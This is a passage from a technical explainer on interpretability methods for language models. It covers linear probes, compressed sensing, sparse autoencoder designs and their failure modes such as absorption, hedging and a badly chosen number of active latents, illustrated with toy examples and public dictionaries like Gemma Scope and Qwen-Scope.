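This grows in proportion to k instead of k². For the 100 active features above, with an error of 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, the formula gives about 12,000 dimensions, which is five times the width of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, though the bound is conservative. Linear readouts therefore work much better on typical inputs than in the worst case, but 100 equally strong features are still too many to read without error in a layer of that size.

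Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction the model adds when the feature is present. A readout needs to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. Suppose French has the direction (1, 3) and formality has (0, 1). The readout (1, 0) is 72 degrees from the French direction, but it returns exactly the strength of French because formality contributes nothing to the first coordinate.

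A direction that detects a concept perfectly can be a poor one for changing it. If each unit of French adds (1, 3) to the hidden vector and each unit of formality adds (0, 1), the readout direction (1, 0) measures French exactly. But (1, 0) = (1, 3) − 3 × (0, 1), so adding it to the hidden vector adds one unit of French and removes three units of formality.

### Probing a few neurons at a time

In a real model nobody knows the feature directions, so researchers train probes on labelled examples. An ordinary probe may use every coordinate, which makes it hard to locate the information. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to a small number of MLP neurons and searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards, but the study provided some of the first detailed examples of both clean and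 mixed neurons in language models.

One neuron responded to French text. The researchers recorded its value on every token to check that it did not respond only to some French words, such as nouns. Setting single neurons of this kind to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore be a good detector and still have little effect on the model's predictions, perhaps because other neurons serve the same function.

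Even this neuron was not perfectly selective, since it also responded to French names in English text. The researchers thought it probably had a single meaning but did not consider this proven. A random sample of text would almost certainly miss a second feature that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Features such as the phrase "social security" were spread over several neurons. The phrase has a meaning that its two words lack separately, so a model benefits from detecting the pair. Three neurons in one layer responded to it but mostly not to other phrases containing only one of the words. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else tested.

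The sum works because the neurons all respond to this phrase but have few other triggers in common. Suppose each of the three neurons has a value of 2 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for any other phrase.

A feature that requires several neurons isn't always in superposition. A probe for living female football players might need three neurons because the model has separate, clean neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. Looking at what else each neuron responds to can help distinguish the two cases.

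### What a probe's score can show

A linear probe can fail even when the layer contains the feature, as the one-neuron code for French and football illustrated. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle carry out nonlinear decoding over several steps, so a model might use features that no linear probe can read. A probe may also fail because the training set is too small, the labels do not match the distinction the model makes, or the information is at a different token or in a different layer.

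Shi and colleagues note that a model does not need to recover a feature's exact value to use it. A rough signal that fails a strict test of accuracy might be enough to change the model's choice of the next word.

A probe's success is easier to misread than its failure, because the probe finds whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the intended concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are people with other jobs, the probe may learn to detect politics in general, including phrases such as "the Democratic Party". If the negative examples are random words, it may learn to detect people.

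A high score can hide a neuron's other responses when the inputs that trigger them are rare among the negative examples. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were responses to section headings, which were too rare in the random negative examples to affect the score much.

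Even a probe that detects the right concept shows only that the information is available. A property that mattered in layer 3 may still be readable from the residual stream in layer 20, even if no later layer uses it. A flexible probe can also learn to compute a property that the model never computed. A probe limited to a few neurons is less likely to do this, but it can't show what the later layers use either.

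### Checking a model for one concept

Someone who wants to know whether a model represents insider trading, and to flag the tokens where it does, would do better to start with a probe than with a search through neuron labels. Most of the effort goes into choosing the negative examples, which should include lawful share trading, other financial crimes and news about the same companies. The test texts should come from sources that the probe's training set did not cover. Probes trained on shuffled labels show how well a probe can do by chance.

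A probe for a rare concept needs a low false-alarm rate. Suppose the concept is present on one token in 1,000, and the probe has the error rates of the worked example with 100 active features. In 10,000 tokens, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag about 10 tokens correctly and 80 falsely. With a threshold of 0.75, it would flag about 9 correctly and 2 falsely. An accuracy of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples would not reveal this difference.

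If the probe fails, other layers and a nonlinear probe are worth trying before drawing any conclusion. If those fail too, the result shows only that these probes did not find the concept. If the probe succeeds, it may be good enough for monitoring. But to show that the model relies on the concept, one also needs to remove or change the candidate direction and check that behaviour involving insider trading changes while behaviour on the negative examples stays the same. An edit of the same size along a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the layer.

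## Rewriting a layer as a sparse code

A probe can only find a concept that someone thought to look for. To find out what else a layer represents, researchers rewrite each hidden vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much longer list, and only then interpret those directions. They have to learn the list and work out which few directions make up each vector. The second task is easier, and its mathematics explains why the approach could work.

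### Recovering strengths when the directions are known

Suppose a layer has m dimensions and d features, with d larger than m, and we know every feature direction. To find each feature's strength in a hidden vector h, we solve h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … for the strengths. This gives m equations, one per coordinate, for d unknowns, so infinitely many sets of strengths fit. But if only a small number k of the features are active, there may be just one sparse solution. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when this happens.

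Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that finding the solution with the fewest nonzero strengths is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Basis pursuit, the nonlinear decoder mentioned earlier, instead looks for the solution with the smallest total |f₁| + |f₂| + …, which a computer can find efficiently. Shi and colleagues explain that under suitable conditions this is also the true sparse solution. Basis pursuit needs a width of only order k log(d/k), which is about 510 in the earlier example of 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, with 100 active. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so this does not prove that 2,304 dimensions are enough, but it suggests that a search could do much better than the linear readout, which reported about 130 features that were absent.

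Recovering a sparse code also requires that no two codes with k nonzero strengths produce the same hidden vector. Two such codes differ in at most 2k places, so they can produce the same vector if some combination of 2k directions adds up to zero. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring any combination of a few directions to be nearly as long as it would be if the directions were perpendicular. Random directions satisfy this property with high probability in a wide enough layer, but nobody can check it for a trained transformer without first knowing the feature directions.

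### Three directions in a plane

In the plane with French at (1, 0), football at (−0.5, 0.87) and legal at (−0.5, −0.87), a search can recover feature strengths that dot products get wrong. A text with French and football both at strength 1 has the hidden vector (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which a ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0). This single pass identifies the right features but halves their strengths, because each feature lowers the other's dot product by 0.5.

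A search covers every set of strengths that would produce the vector. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged, and the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If strengths can't be negative, t must be at least zero. Setting t = 0 gives both the fewest active features and the smallest total strength, so the search returns the correct answer, (1, 1, 0).

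| True strengths | Hidden vector | One pass with a ReLU | Sparsest nonnegative solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When all three features have strength 1, they cancel and give the same hidden vector as a text with none of them, so no decoder can recover them. The search also depends on strengths never being negative. If they could be, t = −1 would give (0, 0, −1) for the text about French and football, which is wrong even though it has only one active feature.

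No choice of weights would make the single pass work. To detect French, it would compute ReLU(u · h + b) for some direction u and constant b. The result should be 1 for French alone, French with football, and French with legal, whose hidden vectors are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). These three points don't lie on a line, so u · h + b can equal 1 at all of them only if it equals 1 everywhere, which would detect French in every text. The search succeeds because it considers all the features together, whereas a single pass computes each feature's strength only from that feature's own reading.

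### The case for a single pass

Bricken and colleagues nevertheless chose to compute the strengths in a single pass. They had tried several of the classic methods, which search for the strengths on each input separately, but ran into problems with overfitting. A single pass also takes little enough compute to allow training on billions of hidden vectors, which they considered necessary for a model that had learned from a large and varied body of text.

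They also worried that a search might be too powerful. A transformer's layers take dot products and apply a simple nonlinear function, and they don't solve NP-hard problems. A search could therefore recover features that are present in the hidden vector but that the model cannot use. An encoder built like an MLP layer should read features about as well as the model does.

Shi and colleagues consider this second argument plausible but untested. It also leaves out the possibility that a transformer decodes some features over several layers.

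A compromise between the two is to let the single pass decide which features are active, then solve only for their strengths. In the plane, this turns (0.5, 0.5, 0) into the correct (1, 1, 0). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tried this on hidden vectors from a language model and found that it noticeably improved the reconstruction.

### Learning the directions

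Nobody knows the feature directions in a trained transformer. Dictionary learning looks for a list of directions that can rebuild each hidden vector in a large collection using only a few directions at a time. Arora and colleagues did the same with word vectors to look for the senses of "tie". Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, so they can't find more features than there are dimensions.

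The plane shows why many examples help. When a text has only one active feature, its hidden vector lies on one of three rays from the origin, one for each feature. A plot of a few hundred such vectors would show the three directions. The vectors of texts with two active features fill the space between the rays. The more features are active together, the harder it is to tell which directions correspond to features.

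The theory here is much weaker than for known directions. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that one variant of the usual method recovers the true features if the data follow a particular statistical model. They also describe an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which the best possible solution matched the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

Even a sparse code with low reconstruction error may reveal nothing about the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited list of directions could cover the whole space so densely that a single direction would rebuild each vector almost perfectly.

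### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and the single-pass readout together. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder turns a hidden vector h into a longer list of latents z, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation ĥ of the hidden vector:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each row of the matrix E is the direction the autoencoder uses to compute one latent. The corresponding column of D is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction, and the columns of D form the dictionary. The autoencoder subtracts the constant vector c from h before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so the latents only have to represent how h differs from c. As in the toy model of superposition, negative entries in b remove weak interference.

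E and D are separate matrices because the best direction for reading out a feature may differ from the feature's own direction. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions per layer, a code with 16,384 latents gives each matrix about 38 million entries.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average over many tokens of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total strength of the latents, which basis pursuit also minimises. Raising λ makes the code sparser and the reconstruction worse. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly without finding any structure in it.

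The autoencoder could avoid most of the penalty by making every latent a hundred times smaller and every dictionary direction a hundred times longer. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

### Training one on a real layer

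Researchers most often train the sparse code on the residual stream after a given layer. The stream is narrower than the middle of the MLP, so training takes less compute. It also holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, which should help with features that several layers build together. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues chose a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough for many features to have formed but before the model specialises in predicting the next token.

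Most dictionaries cover one layer, which makes it hard to follow a feature through the model. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary on the vectors from every layer of a model. They expected a latent to switch on at one layer and stay on, since the residual stream keeps information until a later layer cancels it. Over many tokens, individual latents were active at several layers. But on any one token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. Researchers who use a shared dictionary therefore still have to choose a layer.

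**Collecting hidden vectors.** The researchers then run ordinary text through the model and save the hidden vectors. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest autoencoder. The vectors usually need rescaling, because their lengths vary greatly between layers and the same penalty λ would otherwise have a different effect in each. Unusually long vectors can also distort training, because squared error gives them disproportionate weight. For *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, the developers removed the longest vectors, many of which came from the first token of a text.

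**Number of latents.** Nobody knows how many features a layer has, so researchers guess how many latents to use, within the limits of their compute. They commonly choose between eight and a few hundred times the layer's number of dimensions. More latents lower the reconstruction error but require more training data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

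**Dead latents.** Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. A latent that is zero on every input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient to improve it. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died.

Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the dead latents so that they responded to hidden vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues used two other measures. They started training with each latent's reading direction equal to its dictionary direction, so that every latent began by detecting what it would add. They also gave the dead latents a task of their own. If e = h − ĥ is what the active latents fail to rebuild, the dead latents with the highest readings produce an estimate ê of it, and training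 minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖e − ê‖².

Lawson and colleagues, who used the same method, set α to 1/32, as did the Qwen Team. The extra term pushes dead latents towards whatever the dictionary is missing. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder were dead, though that is still more than a million unused directions.

Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers usually give a language model texts that activate a latent and ask it for a short description. The same illusion that affects neurons can occur here, especially if the model sees only the texts that activate the latent most strongly. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well on an automatic test that mainly rewarded covering all the activations, though it also covers many phrases that don't activate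 the latent.

A better test includes texts on which the latent is inactive. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues ran such a test for *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of dictionaries from Google. They had a language model describe a latent using both active and inactive texts, then use the description to sort a shuffled list of texts. Latents that were active less often tended to get better scores. A good score shows that the description predicts when a latent is active, but it doesn't show that the model uses the latent's direction.

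### Keeping few latents active

The L1 penalty has a side effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength f, and its dictionary direction is perpendicular to all the others in use. Its latent z then adds (f − z)² + λz to the loss, which is lowest when

z = f − λ/2.

With a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a latent activation of 0.9, one of strength 0.3 gets 0.2, and one of strength 0.1 gets zero. The penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also makes those that stay active too small, and weak features lose the largest share of their strength.

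To test whether an autoencoder's encoder underestimates the strengths of active latents, Gao and colleagues kept its choice of active latents and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, the best strengths were larger on average than the encoder's. Most later designs try to limit the number of active latents without reducing their strengths.

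The gated autoencoders of Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) compute two values for each latent, one to decide whether it is active and one to set its strength. The penalty applies only to the first. According to Shi and colleagues, this removed the average shrinkage in the main experiments. At many sites, gated autoencoders needed only about half as many active latents for the same accuracy. Most of this gain came from better dictionary directions, and only a small part came from correcting the strengths. In a blind comparison, people found latents from the gated and earlier designs about equally interpretable.

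**TopK.** This design, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on image data, has no penalty. The encoder takes all the readings, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(h − c)).

Training then minimises only the reconstruction error. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of trying values of λ until the number is right. In the shrinkage test, the best strengths for TopK were on average no larger than the encoder's. TopK also reconstructed hidden vectors better than the L1 design at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with the number of latents. Correcting the strengths in the L1 design closed only part of this gap, so shrinkage can't be the only reason.

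The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. The autoencoder also adapts to the k it was trained with, so allowing many more latents per token later makes the reconstruction worse. Training with two values of k at once largely prevents this.

**BatchTopK** applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. Suppose the limit is two latents per token, and the highest readings are 5, 4 and 3 for one token and 2, 1 and 0.5 for another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings across both tokens, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. The average is still two, but during training a token's code depends on which other tokens are in the batch.

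JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, and lower ones become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a reading of 0.8 stays 0.8. An ordinary ReLU would need a bias of −0.5 to zero out the same readings, and that bias would also reduce 0.8 to 0.3.

The loss then charges for the number of active latents, which is what the L1 penalty was standing in for all along. The difficulty is that a small change in a threshold usually leaves this number exactly the same, so gradient descent can't tell which way to move. Training therefore uses an approximation to the slope near each threshold. McDougall and colleagues aim for a particular number of active latents, L, with the penalty

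λ × (2/L) × (number active − L)².

They add a second penalty on latents that are active too often, which can eliminate all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

No design is clearly best. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that TopK performed best overall in their comparison, while McDougall and colleagues at Google consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. Shi and colleagues caution that the published comparisons of Gated and TopK differ in how they match widths, measure accuracy and handle dead latents. All these designs still compute each latent in a single pass. In the plane example, if the autoencoder projects onto the three feature directions, TopK with k = 2 returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the text about French and football, and so does JumpReLU with any threshold below 0.5.

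### From one small layer to whole model families

Researchers had applied sparse dictionaries to language models before 2023. Yun and colleagues (2021) learned one for several layers of the residual stream using an iterative search, and Sharkey and colleagues published an interim report on sparse autoencoders in 2022. Two studies in autumn 2023 made the method popular.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest language model that has an MLP. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team had first tried to train models whose neurons each responded to one feature, by allowing very few to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They then left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its hidden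 vectors.

"Towards Monosemanticity" examines one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail and concludes that the typical latent is interpretable and that several correspond to no single neuron. Each latent's effect on the next token provides an independent check on its interpretation, because training uses only the hidden vectors, not the model's predictions, and so doesn't force that effect to agree with the texts that activate the latent. For the latents examined most closely, the two agreed. But the researchers found no single number that shows whether an autoencoder is working well, as loss does for a language model.

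Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied the method to Pythia models. In both studies, the learned directions were easier to interpret than the model's own coordinates. Both used tiny models, however, so whether the method would work on a commercial one was an open question.

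In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the hidden vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of those vectors.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
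| 33.6 million | about 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only a little over four times as many in use. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, published a few weeks later, had about 15 million in use, more than the largest dictionary had.

The best-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, even though the autoencoder had only been trained on text. This is good evidence that the direction represents the bridge and not just the words. Other latents responded to neuroscience, errors in code, and deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the deception latents, since a model can represent lying without lying. They also said they had no rigorous way to judge whether the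 latents captured the model's computations.

Few researchers outside large companies could afford to repeat such work. In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released the first *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for anyone to use. They trained the autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on some layers of the 27B model. According to Shi and colleagues, this took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

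*Gemma Scope 2* does the same for the five Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Each layer has dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. These have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, with a target of 10 or 100 active per token. More settings are available at four depths, including residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents. McDougall and colleagues trained the dictionaries with a "Matryoshka" method, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

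They also released versions for the chat models, made by training the original dictionaries further on the chat models' responses. This works because most latents stay useful when a developer turns a base model into a chat model. Fine-tuning a model can still change its sparse code a great deal. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B on logical reasoning problems and compared its hidden vectors before and after. In a late layer, their cosine similarity was 0.960, but the similarity of their sparse codes in a dictionary of 262,000 latents was 0.557.

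Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning rewrites specific features while leaving the overall vector almost unchanged. But part of the difference may come from the measurement. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length. A sparse code can also magnify small shifts, because a latent just above its threshold drops to zero when its reading falls slightly.

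In May 2026 the Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope*, a set of dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Based on the reported layer counts, there are 544 dictionaries. Each has between 32,000 and 128,000 latents and uses TopK to keep 50 or 100 of them active. The widest dictionaries, with 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, are for the two models that activate only a few blocks of neurons per token.

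The public dictionaries are therefore far smaller than those Anthropic and OpenAI trained on their own models in 2024. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger a dictionary has to be to have a latent for it. A dictionary of 64,000 latents may have one for financial crime in general but none for insider trading, even if the model represents insider trading separately.

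## Errors that sparse recoding introduces

A wider dictionary might add the missing latent for insider trading, but the latent for financial crime could then stop responding to insider trading. Researchers call this absorption. It happens because training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and the code that does this best may not list the model's features.

Absorption and several related errors (splitting, hedging and the mixing caused by a badly chosen L0) occur even when the true features are perfectly separate. The method itself causes them, so finding them in a dictionary is no evidence that the model's own features overlap. Other errors arise because sparse recoding assumes that features are sparse and have one direction each, which is not true of everything a layer represents.

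### Absorption

Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for "sport" and "football", each with strength 1 when present. Every football text is about sport, so football never appears without sport. Two codes with one latent per feature could represent these texts:

| Text | Probability | Faithful code (sport, football) | Absorbing code (sport, football) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
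| Sport but not football | 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Football | 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both codes reconstruct every text perfectly, because the football latent in the absorbing code adds the sport direction as well as its own. But the L1 penalty charges for the total strength of the latents. The faithful code has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and the absorbing code has one of 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. Training therefore favours a sport latent that is zero on every text about football. (If all dictionary directions must have length 1, the football latent needs a strength of 1.41 to add both features, and the penalty is 0.62, which is still below 0.8.)

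Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that absorption lowers the penalty for any two perpendicular features of equal strength if one appears only with the other. They also showed that partial absorption lowers it. If the football latent takes over a fraction δ of the sport direction, the penalty falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.3δ. The proof compares only codes of this form, so it does not show that the best possible code absorbs. However, the autoencoders they trained on such data did absorb, while the same kind of autoencoder recovered the features exactly when they occurred independently.

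Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent's activation dropped from 1 to 0.22 when the specific feature was present, or to zero if the general feature was also a little weaker than usual.

The best-known example in a language model comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. One latent seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction aligns with a probe for the letter S only about a fifth as much as the S latent's direction does. But on "short", its activation is about five times the S latent's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction.

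Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by editing the "short" latent. Setting it to zero made the model much less likely to name the correct first letter, but had almost no effect if they first removed the S direction from the latent. The model still represents that "short" starts with S, but anyone relying on the "starts with S" latent would miss it. Reading the texts that most strongly activate that latent would not help them find the gap, because those texts all start with S.

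The researchers found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They counted tokens where a probe identified the first letter but the latents for that letter were all zero and a single other latent carried the information. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate reached about 35% and rose with wider and sparser dictionaries. This rate is probably an underestimate, because the count omits partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The count also depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and it covers only spelling.

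### Matryoshka training

Absorption works only if the specific latent is there to supply the missing direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore required small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the hidden vector on their own. The smallest part consists of the first latents on the list, the next part adds more, and so on up to the full dictionary. If ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, training minimises the sum of

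‖h − ĥₘ‖²

over all the chosen sizes m, plus a term that revives dead latents.

In the sport example, suppose the smallest part contains only the sport latent. On a football text, the squared error is 1 if the latent is active, because it cannot supply the football direction, and 2 if it is inactive. Switching the latent off on football texts therefore adds 0.3 to that part's average error, so absorption is now penalized.

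For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 latents with nested parts of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 with 40 latents active per token, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It also represented first-letter information with one latent, while the ordinary dictionary spread it over three on average.

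Matryoshka training made the reconstruction slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the hidden vectors instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the model, its loss was about the same for both designs, at least at higher values of L0. These drawbacks are minor for anyone who needs a general latent to cover all its cases. But Matryoshka training imposes a hierarchy from general to specific, so finding that hierarchy in the dictionary does not show that the model uses it.

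### Hedging

The small parts of a Matryoshka dictionary have too few latents for all the features, which causes a different error. Suppose again that a dictionary has only one latent for sport and football. If its direction is exactly sport, it misses football in 30% of texts, with an average squared error of 0.3. If its direction is sport plus 0.6 of football, it adds too much football to other sports texts and too little to football texts, but the average error falls to

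0.2 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.12.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this error and studied it by training autoencoders with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The latent mainly represented the first feature, but what it picked up from the second depended on how often the two occurred together:

| When the second feature appears | What the latent picks up from it |
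|---|---|
| Independently of the first | Nothing |
| Only with the first | About a quarter as much as from the first |
| More often with the first than without it | A positive amount, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Less often with the first than without it | A negative amount |

The case in the last row is the most serious problem, because most concepts in language have many others that they rarely occur with. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help in this case, because a negative component never makes the latent activate more often.

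Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and absorption from the pressure towards sparsity. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and trained it further. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose some of the direction that a new latent now covers. They subtracted the change expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as they increased the width from 128 to 65,536 latents, but every dictionary still showed some. One added latent responded to stylesheet (CSS) files in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking such files.

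Hedging adds the specific feature to the general latent, and absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave the small parts of a Matryoshka dictionary less weight in training. With the right weight, a toy dictionary recovered its features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, they got the best results on several measures by giving each part about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. They could not explain why higher weights did better on one measure of how well a dictionary isolates unwanted correlations. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance the two errors for every feature.

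Shi and colleagues point out that a merged latent can describe the model correctly, because the model may itself merge features that tend to occur together.

### Choosing how many latents are active

A dictionary with enough latents can still merge features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were present on average, and trained dictionaries of 50 latents with different values of L0. The dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed several features.

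The mixed dictionary did better on its training objective, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88 for the true feature directions, also limited to five at a time. A correct dictionary with five active latents omits about six features, but a mixed one can use the presence of one feature to predict which others are likely to be there. The researchers proved that training moves away from the correct dictionary whenever L0 is too low, even if it starts there. In a smaller experiment, lowering L0 from the correct value of 2 to 1.8 was enough to cause this.

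This casts doubt on the usual practice of comparing designs by how well they reconstruct hidden vectors at a given sparsity. At a low L0, a perfect dictionary would lose that comparison. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test using artificial data with known features, every design except Matryoshka explained a larger share of the variance as the features became more correlated. Dead latents seem to have caused Matryoshka's different result. A better reconstruction may therefore come from mixing correlated features.

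Nobody knows the right L0 for a real layer, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary directions and finding the L0 that minimizes this average. The directions should overlap more if many latents mix the same features. This method found the correct L0 in their toy model. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200.

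In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the measure's curve was almost flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one. It also requires training a series of dictionaries. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, so a single L0 may not suit them all. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, performed much better than BatchTopK when L0 was high.

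Many public dictionaries, including some in *Qwen-Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2*, have an L0 below 100. The results on Gemma and Llama suggest this may be too low, although the right value could differ between models, layers and concepts. In the earlier study of absorption, Chanin and colleagues found that latents for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the results varied by letter.

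When training a dictionary, starting with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. In the toy model, lowering L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training still produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents mixed.

### Splitting and combining features

Widening a dictionary often replaces one general latent with several specific ones. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, for example, the feature "starts with L" has one latent for the capital letter and another for the lower-case letter. This splitting does little harm because both latents have clear meanings and are easy to find.

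A dictionary can also split features when there is no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) with points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions. The natural code has two latents, one per cloud, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed directions had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra directions can capture some of the random scatter around each cloud's centre.

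Makelov and colleagues also found a less tidy split in GPT-2 small. In a task where the model must work out who received something, a yes-or-no property of the names' positions was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common theme. Splits like this make it harder to find a feature by inspecting latents one at a time. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the model.

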